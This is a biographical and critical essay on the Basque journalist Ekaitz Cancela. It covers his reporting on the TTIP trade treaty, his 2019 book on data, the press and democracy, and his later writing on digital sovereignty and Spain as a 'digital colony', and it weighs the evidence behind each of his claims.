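# Ekaitz Cancela: journalist, editor and critic of digital capitalism

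## Training and early journalism

Ekaitz Cancela is a Basque journalist, author and editor who writes in Spanish about technology companies, the state and democracy. Born in 1993 in Barakaldo, an industrial town beside Bilbao, he started out reporting on European trade policy and has since become one of the better-known critics of Google, Amazon and their peers in the Spanish-language press. By the spring of 2023, he was an editor at The Syllabus, a service that selects articles, books and talks, and a doctoral student at the Open University of Catalonia, studying the transformation of the state in the digital age (Planas Bou, 2023). He was also one of the people behind Verso Libros, a new publishing cooperative (Grodira, 2023).

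People read Cancela mainly for his argument about ownership. He repeatedly asks who owns the data and the machines, and what a public authority or a neighbourhood could do with them instead. He also cares about privacy and children's screen time, the subjects of much press criticism of technology.

A few terms recur in his work. Digital capitalism means an economy in which profit depends on privately owned data, software, networks and computing infrastructure. Big Tech means the largest technology companies, chiefly Google, Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook), Apple and Microsoft. A platform is a privately run online service that users, sellers, workers or publishers must go through to reach one another, as drivers and passengers do with Uber. Digital sovereignty is the power of a state or community to make decisions about the data, networks and software it depends on.

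Scholars disagree about whether digitalisation has changed the structure of the economy. Some say it has not, because finance and property still carry so much weight. *A Guide to Understanding and Combatting Digital Capitalism* rejects that view, arguing that digital firms matter beyond their market share because they supply the infrastructure on which people communicate and organisations run, and make new kinds of social control possible. The guide also cites Cancela's warning that the urge to name the spirit of the times produces many superficial labels for capitalism.

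### A degree thesis and a year in Brussels

Cancela earned degrees in journalism and in advertising and public relations at the University of the Basque Country, then a master's in philosophy of history at the Autonomous University of Madrid, according to the author's note to his paper *A vueltas con el concepto de soberanía (digital)* (2021). His first big subject was the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade treaty that the European Union and the United States had been negotiating since 2013. He wrote his final undergraduate thesis on it, and a professor urged him to continue the work and publish.

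Cancela described his research on TTIP in La Marea's *El TTIP anticipa el futuro* (2016), an interview from the day he presented the resulting book in Madrid. At first he had a job in the city and worked on the treaty at night. He then moved to Brussels, planning to spend a few months there, but stayed a year. He attended the European Parliament's debates on TTIP and any other events he could find on the subject, and met lobbyists and think-tank staff who agreed to talk off the record. He said he was no expert in trade, so he read a great deal and relied on lawyers and specialists. Readers cannot check what he was told off the record, but those conversations showed him who knew what. He recalled a member of the European Parliament who was surprised to find that BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, had negotiating documents that she did not.

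Critics of TTIP commonly complained about its secrecy. In May 2016, Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of negotiating papers. La Marea's *El TTIP es un atentado contra nuestras libertades y derechos* (2016) reported that the papers revealed American pressure to lower European environmental and food requirements. Cancela's position was fairly moderate. He accepted that negotiators need discretion but objected to opacity because it confirms whatever the public already suspects.

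Spain had little reporting of this kind. Global Voices' *Seeking ‘Brave Journalists’ in Spain to Investigate the TTIP Trade Agreement* (2015) described a coalition of parties, social movements and associations campaigning for transparency, and the independent outlets covering the subject. A month earlier, La Marea's *¿Qué lobbies manejan los hilos del TTIP?* had reported how little the larger papers covered the treaty. El Mundo's archive held 18 items on it from two years of talks. El País had mentioned it four times in two months, twice in readers' letters and twice in opinion pieces by supporters. When the European Commission held a public consultation on one of the treaty's most disputed parts, 2 per cent of the 150,000 replies from citizens came from Spain.

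Cancela has said that his first article on the treaty appeared in La Marea and dealt with lobbying. It is uncertain whether this was that article, but it gives a fair idea of the evidence available to critics. Most of it came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group. While the Commission's trade department prepared the talks in 2012 and 2013, 298 interested parties lobbied it, 269 of them from the private sector. For each meeting with a trade union or consumer group, officials held about twenty with companies and industry federations. Agribusiness accounted for 113 of 560 meetings. The campaigners asked the Commission for its records in April 2013. EU law requires an answer within 15 working days, but they waited 14 months, and officials had blanked out parts of what they sent. These figures show who had access to officials, but critics had to examine the treaty's design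 to judge what that access achieved.

### *El TTIP y sus efectos colaterales*

Martínez Roca, an imprint of the Planeta group, published *El TTIP y sus efectos colaterales* ("TTIP and its collateral effects") on 25 October 2016. Planeta marketed it as a guide for general readers and said Cancela had learned to supply solid arguments for public debate at porCausa, a Spanish foundation for investigative journalism. Cancela called the book critical of the treaty but said he had written it so that anyone could follow it. He thought much of the criticism he had come across was superficial.

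The proposed treaty would cover more than 40 per cent of world output and a third of trade flows, according to a commentary by Steinberg for the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank. Cancela objected to two legally binding mechanisms in it. Under regulatory cooperation, the two sides would discuss planned rules with each other and with affected businesses at an early stage, which in his view let companies shape decisions before any political debate. Under investor arbitration, a foreign company could bring a claim against a state before a panel of arbitrators. He argued that together these gave multinationals a way around the legislative process and something to invoke whenever a government proposed a law they disliked, and he thought their purpose was to intimidate.

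Cancela then made a broader argument about power, drawing on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who described modern societies as passing from a "solid" to a "liquid" state. He said that the powerful wanted to be free of control, and that TTIP offered a new elite the chance to rise above states, like the gods of Greek myth, while citizens lost rights. He called it the first step towards a world in which companies are gods and citizens mere consumers.

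The argument about intimidation is serious but hard to test, because a law that a minister quietly drops leaves few traces. Cancela's claim that TTIP and TiSA, a parallel agreement on services, were the first to propose such mechanisms is weaker. Investment treaties had allowed companies to sue states for decades, and the North American Free Trade Agreement had done so since 1994. Other writers thought the alarm excessive. Steinberg's commentary welcomed a book by Gabriel Siles-Brügge and Ferdi De Ville, academics at Manchester and Ghent, who found that supporters had inflated the economic and geopolitical benefits and that opponents had less reason than they believed to fear for the European social model. Cancela agreed that the benefits were inflated but would have disputed the finding about opponents' fears.

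Unlike much of the campaign, Cancela did not want to scrap trade agreements. He thought the TTIP negotiators were building a geopolitical tool for isolating China, and he wanted the treaty to be an alliance in favour of those who lose from economic change. He proposed adding clauses to raise social and environmental standards for the 800 million people it would cover, and redirecting the negotiating effort towards fairer tax systems on both sides of the Atlantic. He added that none of this could work if national governments gave up the power to decide labour and tax policy. He did not explain in the interview how the same governments that were negotiating TTIP would come to sign such a text.

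Cancela was already impatient with the left and wanted it to stop fighting wars its grandparents had lost. At an event in Brussels, he had asked Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, how his political project would deal with China. By Cancela's account, Varoufakis answered only that he opposed TTIP and its Pacific counterpart, which Cancela did not consider a plan. France's National Front did have a plan, a return to the 1960s and 1970s, but he considered it wholly unworkable. He regarded the choice voters were left with, between free trade and protectionism, as false, and thought the left would have to drop some taboos and ally with other forces to offer an alternative. Otherwise, he warned, industrial and technological interests unaccountable to voters would set the direction.

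By 2016 Cancela was writing about technology companies, but only as a minor subject. He said that Microsoft and Facebook are to present-day capitalism what Rockefeller was to an earlier one. His fullest example was Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company. It and its German and French counterparts could not compete with the American technology firms, so they pressed for lighter regulation at home, at some risk to users' privacy and to net neutrality, the principle that a network operator must treat all traffic alike. His observation explains why European companies might back deregulation that also helps their rivals. But he treated data only as something private that a citizen could lose. The idea that data are a productive resource, which the public might claim, came later.

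Cancela expected the treaty to survive. He guessed that TTIP would arrive in 2017 or 2018, delayed by votes that included an Italian referendum and the French and German elections. The interview appeared on 7 November 2016. The next day the United States elected Donald Trump, and the negotiations stopped. In April 2019 the EU's member governments declared the old negotiating mandate obsolete. Some contemporaries had judged the treaty's prospects better. *El TTIP*, a Spanish study written three years into the talks, already listed the American presidential campaign, Brexit and the resistance of civil society in Europe among the obstacles. Because the talks failed, the book lost its immediate use within weeks of publication. The two mechanisms never operated between the EU and the United States, so his predictions about them remain untested.

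### Articles on cities and schools

Planeta's author note listed eldiario.es, Univisión and El País among the outlets where he had written about the treaty. Later biographies name smaller outlets. Barcelona Metròpolis (2019) introduced him as a frequent contributor to El Salto and La Marea, and the publisher Herder's short biography, *Ekaitz Cancela*, names the same two. La Marea is a magazine and website owned by a cooperative, founded after a left-wing national daily stopped printing in 2012. El Salto, which succeeded the activist newspaper Diagonal in 2017, is also a cooperative and is funded largely by its subscribers. Both contrast themselves with a press that depends on banks and large advertisers. Palomo's thesis on Spanish journalism cites a count of 23 financial institutions among the shareholders of the main media groups.

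By January 2019 Cancela had finished his second book, *Despertar del sueño tecnológico*, which he had begun in Brussels, and his subject had changed from trade to data. In *The ecosystem of knowledge as a common asset* (2019), an essay for the Barcelona city council's magazine *Barcelona Metròpolis*, he argued that sensors, facial recognition cameras and connected devices turn the movements of city dwellers into data, which a handful of mostly American companies turn into services. City governments short of money then buy basic services from these same firms, he wrote, while the firms avoid the taxes that might have paid for a public alternative. He also argued that when companies hold the knowledge of how a city works, they build what is profitable, and machines that might improve transport, housing or health care never get built.

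Cancela proposed treating this knowledge as a common asset, managed jointly by neighbourhood associations, social movements and local traders. Residents of the poorest districts could run networks of smart thermostats to reduce energy poverty, provided somebody guaranteed them the material means. Blocks of flats in tourist streets could decide on licences for hotels and restaurants. Self-driving technology could go into buses before private cars for the rich. He also called for nationalisations and for laws against financial speculation. The essay lacks evidence, as it names no contract, no sum of money and no city service that had passed into a company's hands. It also doesn't consider what happens when neighbours disagree, or when the residents of a block vote for their own comfort against the interests of people who work in the restaurants downstairs.

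Cancela (2020) applied the argument to education in *La escuela inteligente de Silicon Valley*, which La Marea published on 28 July, a few months after the pandemic closed Spain's schools. In his account, technology companies first take over what he called the back of the school, meaning the servers and cloud services out of sight of the classroom. They then develop applications that run only on their own systems. Google offers free teaching software and receives data about teachers and pupils in return. Finally, algorithms use the data to predict which kind of work each child will do best, and steer the child towards it.

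He cited figures for the first steps. Google's Chromebooks made up 60 per cent of the laptops and tablets acquired for American classrooms in 2018, up from 5 per cent in 2012. Microsoft had 22 per cent in 2018 and Apple 18. In Spain, the Balearic government had spent 850,000 euros on 3,000 such devices, citing the emergency, and the national government had announced a 260-million-euro plan that included half a million devices. The University of the Basque Country, where he had studied, had handed its email to Microsoft, and the Carlos III University in Madrid had chosen Google. He also reported a counterexample to his gloomier conclusions. In Catalonia, the association Xnet had persuaded the regional government to commit to curbing Google in schools, which showed that a public authority could still choose otherwise.

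Cancela's examples of surveillance were mostly American. A school district in Huntsville, Alabama, paid a former FBI agent more than 150,000 dollars to monitor pupils' social media, and expelled 14 pupils, 12 of them African American. In his Spanish example, an app launched by the conference of university rectors gave the bank Santander exclusive access to the personal and academic data of students and staff, which it could use to offer them financial services. Cancela drew this example from the journalist Laura Galaup's reporting and credited her.

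The article goes beyond its evidence in its last step, from collecting data to deciding a child's future. Cancela had no doubt that algorithms would displace teachers, a view he attributed to several unnamed academics, and he added that steering children by their data would make social hierarchies look natural. He gave no example of a Spanish school where software had assigned a pupil to a trade. The article gives good evidence for the dependence on a few suppliers and for the point that children without devices at home would fall further behind. His conclusion that the companies are training a permanent reserve of precarious workers is a Marxist interpretation of those facts, and a reader can accept the procurement figures without accepting it.

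## The 2019 book on technology, the press and democracy

Cancela's articles on cities and schools rest on a theory he set out in *Despertar del sueño tecnológico* ("Waking from the technological dream"), which Akal published in 2019. Its subtitle describes it as a chronicle of democracy's defeat by capital. He worked on the book for two years and meant it for anyone with a political conscience, especially journalists. He told La Marea, in *Veo un mundo nuevo en las ruinas del periodismo* (2019), that he wrote it in the past tense so that readers would feel the dystopia around them was already over.

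### Data, class and democracy

The cover shows the Turk, a chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in the late eighteenth century. Spectators saw a puppet that seemed to move the pieces by itself, while a person hidden inside a wooden box directed the game. Cancela thinks people see digital technology in the same way, as magic with no economic interests behind it. He devotes a chapter to artificial intelligence as the latest version of the trick. In an interview with Grodira (2019) for the newspaper Público, he suggested that Google and Amazon put microphones in people's homes less to spy on them than to refine the voice recognition they sell as a cloud service.

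In the academic review *Ensoñaciones algorítmicas*, Juan Luis Nevado Encinas (2020) thought the book was strongest on how this economy came about. During the Cold War, the American government and private firms paid for new communications technology, and companies later took over the networks. After the 1973 oil crisis, capital that earned too little from production moved into financial speculation. After the 2008 crash, data became a new source of profit. Companies use the data to sell advertising and train AI systems, and the resulting services bring in more data. In *Despertar del sueño tecnológico*, Cancela therefore treats data as the means of production of the twenty-first century and wants citizens to own them in common. In another interview about the book, The Startup Founder's *The digitization of the world*, he compared data to a library, a cultural treasure that a society could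 use to plan its economy.

Newspapers matter so much to Cancela because they lost control of their distribution early. A paper with its own presses could reach readers directly, but readers now arrive through a search engine or a social network. In *La renovación de la clase dominante* (2018), a La Marea article that fed into the book, he described Google and Facebook as owning a private digital printing press.

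From this he derives a class conflict. Google and Facebook are the capitalists, and the small publishers who team up with them or take their grants are a petty bourgeoisie. Journalists are the workers. They write articles to suit the search engine, Google uses the articles to sell advertising, and the journalists get a little online reputation in return. Cancela compares them to Uber drivers, but the comparison is only partly right. Uber sets the fare and takes a cut, whereas a reporter's pay and hours still depend on a publisher. The interests of journalists and platforms plainly conflict, but to call this exploitation in Marx's sense, Cancela would have to trace how value passes from the reporter through the publisher to Google. He only sketches this in the interviews.

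Finally, Cancela concludes that liberal democracy has perished because private companies own the channels citizens need to inform themselves and debate. Grodira asked whether the media had always served the ruling class. Cancela agreed that they had, but said the infrastructure was new, with phones replacing the printing press. That answer is weak, since democracies lived for a long time with privately owned presses. He argued more convincingly later in the interview that Facebook can decide who enters the public sphere on a scale no newspaper ever could, and that the pressure to publish constantly leaves journalists free to choose their subjects but not how long they spend on them. These are good reasons to think democracy is weaker, but they don't show that it has perished.

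### Marx, Benjamin and Morozov

Nevado Encinas counted the names in the book. Walter Benjamin, the German Jewish philosopher who died in 1940, appears 97 times, Karl Marx 66 times and Evgeny Morozov, a technology critic born in Belarus in 1984, about 64 times.

Cancela follows Marx in asking who owns the means of production. He also borrows Marx's idea of the reserve army of labour, the unemployed whose presence keeps wages down. He applies it to a generation of precarious workers, whom firms need less each year and can therefore pay less. He regards precarity as the stage before automation.

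Cancela draws on Benjamin's view that culture expresses the economic base without simply reflecting it. This is less mechanical than a crude Marxism in which the economy determines what people think. Cancela gives journalism the role that art had in Benjamin's theory. He also takes the Turk from Benjamin, who used the machine in the first of his theses on the concept of history. Cancela acknowledges a debt to the wider Frankfurt School, but he agrees with Morozov that it was too pessimistic and saw little beyond consumption. He prefers Benjamin's advice that writers should examine their own place in the process of production.

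Most of the book's economics comes from Morozov, including the turn to data after 2008. Its main demand is also his, and in 2015 he gave New Left Review an interview that appeared in Spanish as "Socialise the data centres". Cancela's contribution was to apply that demand to journalism.

### Facebook, the Washington Post and Google

His clearest case is PlayGround, a digital magazine for young readers. La Marea reported that it appeared in eight languages and had more than 30 million followers on social networks. Magallon (2021) reports that up to 44.13 per cent of its readers came from social networks, 94.4 per cent of them through Facebook. Facebook then changed its policy on pages, and PlayGround began 2019 with a collective dismissal. La Marea's interviewer said more than 60 journalists lost their jobs, while Telos, a magazine of the Telefónica Foundation, reported more than 70 employees,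 half the staff. According to Cancela, Facebook had wanted viral articles to feed its network, decided it had enough and changed the algorithm.

The readership figures support the claim of dependence, but Cancela offers no evidence of the motive. Publishers had also had warnings, because Facebook repeatedly changed its news feed between 2008 and 2019 (Elías, 2024). Some of them gambled on video. Mother Jones' *Monsters of the 2010s* (2019) recalled hundreds of layoffs at Mashable, Vice, Mic and other outlets that had rebuilt their newsrooms around it. Advertisers sued Facebook, accusing it of knowingly inflating the viewing figures behind that gamble, and Facebook settled. Cancela also counted BuzzFeed and Vice among the casualties. That January, BuzzFeed cut 220 jobs, 15 per cent of its staff, and Vice cut 250, or 10 per cent, but he does not show how far Facebook was responsible. His forecast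 that El País would survive and the rest of the press would not was much too sweeping, as La Marea itself has survived.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has owned the Washington Post outright since 2013. Cancela argued that it made no difference whether Bezos interfered with the articles, because control of the paper's technology policy was enough for him to have won. He was responding to the Post's February 2019 report on how little tax Bezos paid, which looks like a sign of independence. Cancela said the Post had become a seller of software and El País was a customer of its publishing system, Arc, which was backed by Amazon's cloud services.

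The case shows that a newspaper can come to depend on a competitor for its basic tools. It also shows that Cancela's argument is weak, because if he discounts a critical article but would treat a suppressed one as confirmation, nothing the Post printed could be evidence against him. He was wrong, too, to treat the content as a side issue, since Bezos announced in February 2025 that the opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets.

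Google influences publishers partly by funding them. Cancela reported in 2018 that its European news fund had given more than 115 million euros to over 559 projects in 30 countries since 2015, an average of a little over 200,000 euros each. Spain had 39 of these projects, worth between eight and ten million euros in total. Google's conditions favoured projects that would find new sources of income or change how people consume digital news. Cancela concluded that Google was paying newspapers to compete with one another on land that it owned. Borrowing a phrase from Morozov, he called their gratitude Stockholm syndrome.

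But Cancela names no article that a grant stopped or softened. The same 2018 piece even includes a case in which a grant evidently did not settle what its recipient would think. Morozov wrote his first book with money from George Soros's Open Society foundation, and he later reached the materialist conclusions that Cancela admires.

Cancela's argument about search ranking is stronger, because ranking affects the press even without gifts. Journalists spend more and more of their day trying to get articles to rank well in the search engine, which leaves less time for the articles themselves. In 2018 he also predicted that readers would ask a Google device with artificial intelligence their questions directly, which would make many outlets dispensable. Google has since placed AI-written answers above its search results.

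### The dispute with Juan Carlos Monedero

Cancela complained that the Spanish left had no position on any of this. The only promising sign he saw in Podemos, the left-wing party founded in 2014, was a book by one of its founders, Juan Carlos Monedero, *La izquierda que asaltó el algoritmo* ("The left that stormed the algorithm", 2018). He disagreed with its thesis, arguing that the algorithm is only the machine and that the left should take possession of the resource that feeds it, data. He wanted Podemos to put forward proposals for this even if it had no chance of passing them.

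His view has a good economic basis. A few companies have been accumulating data for years and have spent heavily on training their systems with it, so a newcomer cannot easily catch up. But his best example counts against his view. Facebook hurt PlayGround by changing a rule about what people see, and a complete copy of Facebook's data would not have brought PlayGround's readers back. Whoever owns the data still has to decide how to rank what people publish, and a public network would have to do so from the start.

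### The Commission's fine

On the day of the La Marea interview in March 2019, the European Commission fined Google 1.49 billion euros because its contracts with large websites had restricted or prohibited search advertisements from competing services. Cancela said the fine would change nothing because governments need Google, even for defence services.

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the whole decision, including the fine, on 18 September 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Google AdSense* (2024). The judges upheld most of the Commission's findings. But they found that the Commission had added up the length of successive contracts without checking whether publishers could have switched to a competitor when a contract came up for renewal. It also lacked data on how much of the market the clauses covered in 2016.

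The Commission appealed that December, but the annulment stands for now. On 12 November 2026 Advocate General Kokott, an adviser to the Court of Justice, proposed setting the judgment aside and sending the case back to the General Court, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-826/24 P, Commission v Google*. Her opinion does not bind the judges, though they usually follow such advice, and they will rule in 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *Setback for Google as EU Court adviser backs $1.7b antitrust fine* (2026). *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the fine must be reduced even if the judges agree with her.

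Cancela was therefore right about this fine, but for the wrong reason. The judges based their decision on gaps in the Commission's proof, not on governments' need for Google. The regulators were not powerless either, since Google removed or amended the clauses in September 2016, after the Commission opened proceedings and more than two years before it imposed the fine. In a separate case about the Android operating system, the Court of Justice upheld a fine of around 4.1 billion euros on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). Cancela's objection still holds in one respect, because a fine over contract clauses does not change who controls the data.

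### Public infrastructure, from the city to Europe

Cancela also had little faith in breaking up the companies, which Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes was then proposing. When Grodira reminded him that the United States had split up Standard Oil in 1911, Cancela answered that three Facebooks would still tie people to a capitalist system, through three platforms instead of one. He wanted the public to recover the infrastructure.

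The effort would start in the cities, move up to the state and then to Europe, and later reach out to Africa and Latin America. Europe would build networks and data centres that do not depend on Google, Amazon, Facebook or Huawei's 5G equipment, and distribute computing power to states, regions and cities. Governments could cancel contracts with American firms and invest the money in European, perhaps public, firms. He conceded that investment on this scale would be difficult without reversing austerity.

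The state would supply the means and then withdraw, leaving citizens to solve their problems in their own way. Cancela thought state support was essential. The 15-M protesters of 2011 had built their own social network, N-1, which ended when the movement did. In his view, no alternative tool could last without a different politics behind it.

He said Barcelona and Amsterdam had already begun to apply these ideas, and he praised Francesca Bria, who worked on digital policy in Ada Colau's city government in Barcelona. His historical example was Chile. In the early 1970s Salvador Allende's government linked state-run factories by telex to planners in Santiago, who could follow production daily. The coup of 1973 ended the experiment, and Cancela blames the United States.

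These examples show that public bodies can attempt such things, but he cites no results from either city. Chile's network fits his plan poorly because a national government designed it, and it did not develop from the cities up. It also ended too early for anyone to know whether it could have run an economy.

If governments need Google too much to punish it, as his own interviews suggest, it is hard to see why they would replace it. He also worried about what the conservative PP, Ciudadanos or the far-right Vox would do with a national plan for artificial intelligence based on "Spanish values". Those parties would control public data centres as soon as they won an election. Giving citizens control first might prevent that, but he describes this part of the plan least.

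### Reception

Nevado Encinas listed similar gaps in a footnote. He asked how to socialise data, who should do it, what to do with liberal states, and how to join this cause to other movements for emancipation. He was otherwise sympathetic, calling the book one of the first in Spain to treat digital technology as a structural and political problem. He ranked Cancela above most of the country's critical journalists as a theorist, and welcomed the book's attention to production because so many authors write only about consumption.

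His main objection was that Cancela's Marxism explains too much by ownership. He thought Cancela overestimated how consciously the owners of technology had built their dominance, when they are subject to the same effects as everyone else. He also doubted that showing people the relations of production would be enough to rouse them, which is a serious difficulty for a book that promises an awakening. He called it a slip that Cancela seemed to regret people asserting themselves by race and gender instead of forming class alliances, and he associated this argument with a reactionary drift in part of the left.

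Both Grodira and Nevado Encinas criticized the prose. Grodira complained that its long subordinate sentences showed a lack of editing, and counted 407 footnotes in 444 pages. Nevado Encinas found the book repetitive and far too long for its premises, with confusing chapters and terms that Cancela uses before he introduces them. He thought the more literary passages made up for much of this. Cancela admitted to La Marea that he is sometimes too blunt and could be more concise. When the sequel appeared in 2023, the interviewer in La Marea's *El primer Marx estaba más cerca de Rosalía que de Stalin* found his prose more careful.

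## Research on digital sovereignty and work at The Syllabus

Over the following years, Cancela worked on the questions Nevado Encinas had raised, both in academic journals and as an editor at The Syllabus, which Evgeny Morozov founded.

### The Syllabus

The Syllabus describes selecting material as "knowledge curation" and calls its own method "artisanal automation". It tracks thousands of sources on 60 topics, including climate, migration and populism, and finds hundreds of promising items a day. Human curators then choose those they think deserve attention. Subscribers can adjust their feed by topic, medium and language, and the curators also compile their own editions. Think tanks, foundations, media and companies can order custom selections. Cancela was working there by April 2022 and has the title of editor and curator.

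The Syllabus addresses, in a small way, his complaint that journalists write for search engines. An article can reach its readers because a curator thought it was good, even if few people have shared it. But while the organisation objects to Big Tech's opaque algorithms, it tells visitors little about how its own software sorts material before a person sees it.

The Center for the Advancement of Infrastructural Imagination, a Dutch non-profit that wants alternatives to a public sphere run entirely on privately owned infrastructure, publishes The Syllabus. According to The Syllabus' *Our parent foundation*, the center has a very small budget and asks for donations. In April 2026, The Syllabus' *Transparency* page listed Cancela as an executive director, alongside Morozov, the general manager Marco Ferri and a fiduciary management company. Morozov, the living thinker Cancela draws on most,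 is therefore also his colleague on the board, which is relevant when reading what Cancela writes about Morozov's ideas.

### Morozov and the mode of discovery

In December 2020, Morozov spoke about ways out of digital capitalism at a conference held by Instituto 25M, the think tank of Podemos. Cancela and Aitor Jiménez, a sociologist and lawyer, transcribed, translated and introduced the talk for the journal Teknokultura, where it appeared as Morozov (2021), *Capitalismo digital, ¿cuáles son las posibles salidas?*

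Morozov began by doubting that digital capitalism is a separate kind of capitalism. He attributed Uber's low fares to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, not to clever software, the explanation Uber would prefer. The crisis left investors with a great deal of idle money while interest rates were low and industry looked risky. Some of that money went into Uber, which used it to subsidize rides.

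He then criticised the left for having a defensive programme. Taxing the companies and making them respect privacy was reasonable, he said, but it gave nobody an idea of a non-capitalist future. Some radicals hoped that big data would finally make economic planning work. Morozov had considered this himself but had come to doubt it as a political project, because earlier communist states had concentrated power among technocrats and kept citizens out of economic decisions.

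Morozov's main claim starts from an argument by the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, the planners' old opponents, who defended capitalism as the best way to discover new things and adjust society to them. Morozov calls this a "mode of discovery", in contrast to Marx's mode of production. He thinks the left should accept the description for the sake of argument and then examine the discoveries. Capitalism develops those that somebody can sell and neglects the rest, however useful. If people tried to reinvent the library today, he said, they would probably end up with a company like Amazon charging to analyse every word they read.

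In this view, the way out of digital capitalism is to build institutions in which people can discover new ways of living together, put them into practice and keep revising them. The first test would be surviving climate change. Morozov cited Sci-Hub, a website that lets people download academic papers for free, as a technology that already works like this. He argued that using it led people to see that the normal system of academic publishing was unfair.

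In *Despertar del sueño tecnológico*, Cancela asked who should own the data. Morozov's talk gives public ownership a purpose that the book lacked, by asking what people could invent if profit did not decide which inventions survive. But Morozov did not propose a way for public institutions to decide which discoveries to drop. Hayek's answer was the market, where a firm learns from its losses that people do not want what it has made. Sci-Hub is little help here, since it distributes papers that other people have already paid to produce. Morozov also exaggerated when he said that unprofitable inventions never succeed under capitalism, since Wikipedia has succeeded without making a profit.

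Cancela and Jiménez admitted in their introduction that the text was abstract and not very clear, and the talk itself ended with an apology for being too theoretical. They nevertheless predicted that Morozov's ideas would spread around the world and inspire future revolts.

### Sovereignty from Bodin to Brussels

Cancela was sceptical of the term "technological sovereignty", the subject of the conference where Morozov spoke. In his 2021 article on digital sovereignty, signed Cancela Rodríguez, he complained that people used the word "sovereignty" as a shortcut, without regard to its history.

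He traced that history back to Jean Bodin, who in the sixteenth century placed the sovereign at the top of a pyramid of authority, with absolute and perpetual power that still had to honour contracts and respect private property. Thomas Hobbes gave sovereignty to an artificial person, the state, to which people surrender their power in exchange for order and protection. Emer de Vattel applied the word to relations between countries, defining a sovereign nation as one that governs itself without depending on a foreign power. Jean-Jacques Rousseau placed sovereignty in the will of the people. Cancela observed that Rousseau changed who holds sovereignty but not what it does, because someone still has final authority.

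He thought today's right to privacy reflects Bodin's respect for property and ultimately legitimises the private ownership of data. This is doubtful, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, which people keep after handing their data to a company, whereas someone who sells a house gives up all claim to it.

Cancela thought China followed the classical idea of sovereignty most closely. He relied on research that traces Chinese internet policy to dealings between state agencies and businesses operating across borders, and he rejected the usual Western account, which reduces that policy to authoritarian control. In his view, China pursues technological independence while competing in global capitalism, and no other country's approach to digital sovereignty is as ambitious or effective.

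The European Union could not agree on what it wanted. Within the Commission, Thierry Breton attacked American firms, promoted local industry and favoured making competitors store their data in Europe. Margrethe Vestager preferred a liberal approach, in which common rules would help European industry compete. Cancela was harder on Vestager, saying that her approach had made the EU a superpower in writing rules that none of its competitors respects. But he noticed that big telecommunications companies such as Telefónica liked language like Breton's. Telefónica had sponsored a study of European digital sovereignty, and its chief executive had written the introduction.

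His best evidence was Gaia-X, a project promoted by France and Germany to give Europe its own cloud. Its website listed Palantir, the American data analysis company, among its first members, along with the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. European governments had also dropped Huawei as a 5G supplier when the United States demanded it. Cancela concluded that European digital sovereignty was mostly talk, since no member state had the infrastructure to enforce its own laws.

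He was wrong to say that nobody respects European rules. A year later, *Europe's Third Way to Technological Sovereignty. A Critique* (Cancela and Jiménez, 2022) described China's personal information law as an equivalent of the EU's data protection regulation. The paper was also more critical of China than Cancela had been in 2021, saying that the country's growth had relied on the cheap labour of millions of rural migrants and that the state used facial recognition for repression.

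In 2021 he advised the left to spend less time redefining "sovereignty". Researchers should study how capitalism works and the possibilities and limits of a different economy, he said, citing his own 2020 article in Teknokultura, "No hay alternativa al socialismo" ("There is no alternative to socialism"). They should also revisit the 1970s, when anti-colonial movements demanded a new international order for information. He argued that countries as connected as those of the West would have to make many decisions together, so they should aim for cooperation. In his view, sovereignty should at most prevent any central power from ruling alone.

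That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his praise for China, whose digital policy is effective partly because a central power directs it. Cancela does not explain how a society that distributes power would build data centres and networks on the same scale, and leaves the question to later work.

In 2022 Cancela and Pedro M. Rey-Araújo wrote *Lessons of the Podemos Experiment* for New Left Review, as independent-minded supporters who thought the experiment had run its course. They credited the party with a measurable effect on state policy after it entered government, but pointed out that the two old parties had kept their central role. Podemos's founders had planned to unite people with very different grievances against a corrupt elite, and nobody had questioned that strategy since. Cancela and Rey-Araújo also noted that the protests of 2011 had politicized housing, health care and education,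 but not production.

### Spain as a "digital colony"

In 2023 Cancela was working on his doctorate in the technopolitics group of the Open University of Catalonia, which studies politics conducted through the design and control of technology. It is unclear whether he finished the thesis. His author's note in an American magazine in early 2026 lists him as a writer and editor at The Syllabus and does not mention a doctorate.

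In an article for the journal Ethnopolitics, published online in 2023 and in print in January 2025, Cancela and the Basque political theorist Jule Goikoetxea called Spain an incipient "digital colony". In the 2022 paper, Cancela and Jiménez had already described the whole European Union as being on "the road to the colony" and called Gaia-X "fake technological sovereignty".

In *Spanish Fake Sovereignty*, Cancela and Goikoetxea (2025) examined three government programmes whose names they considered pompous: Digital Spain 2025, the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Spain 2050, a long-term plan for the country. They argue that such plans, which the government presents as a way to give Spain more power abroad, require it to hand legal, social, financial and economic powers to private corporations. In their view, this makes Spain a territory on the periphery of the world economy where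 companies extract data and keep society under surveillance.

They connect this with Spain's minority nations, such as the Basques and Catalans. They argue that the state has privatised popular sovereignty and nation-building, and in the process has discriminated against these nations and used repressive policing. This is the most original part of the thesis, because most discussion of digital sovereignty assumes that a country has a single sovereign people. It also most needs proof of cause and effect. Spain's conflicts with Basque and Catalan nationalism are much older than its contracts with cloud companies, so repression alone cannot show that digital privatisation contributed to it.

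The plans are good evidence of what a government intends, but not of how much control it has lost. Cancela gave more concrete examples in *Sanchismo's Last Stand*, an early 2026 essay in The Ideas Letter about the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. Spain expects more than 90 billion euros of investment in data centres over the next decade. Its defence strategy relies on SpaceX military satellites, and its armed forces use Palantir software in their intelligence systems. Cancela accused Sánchez of regulating what people see, such as by banning social media for children under 16, while giving up control of the underlying infrastructure. The military examples are the strongest evidence, since a state that cannot run its own intelligence systems has lost something that even Bodin would have counted as sovereignty. A foreign data centre is weaker evidence because it still operates under Spanish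 law.

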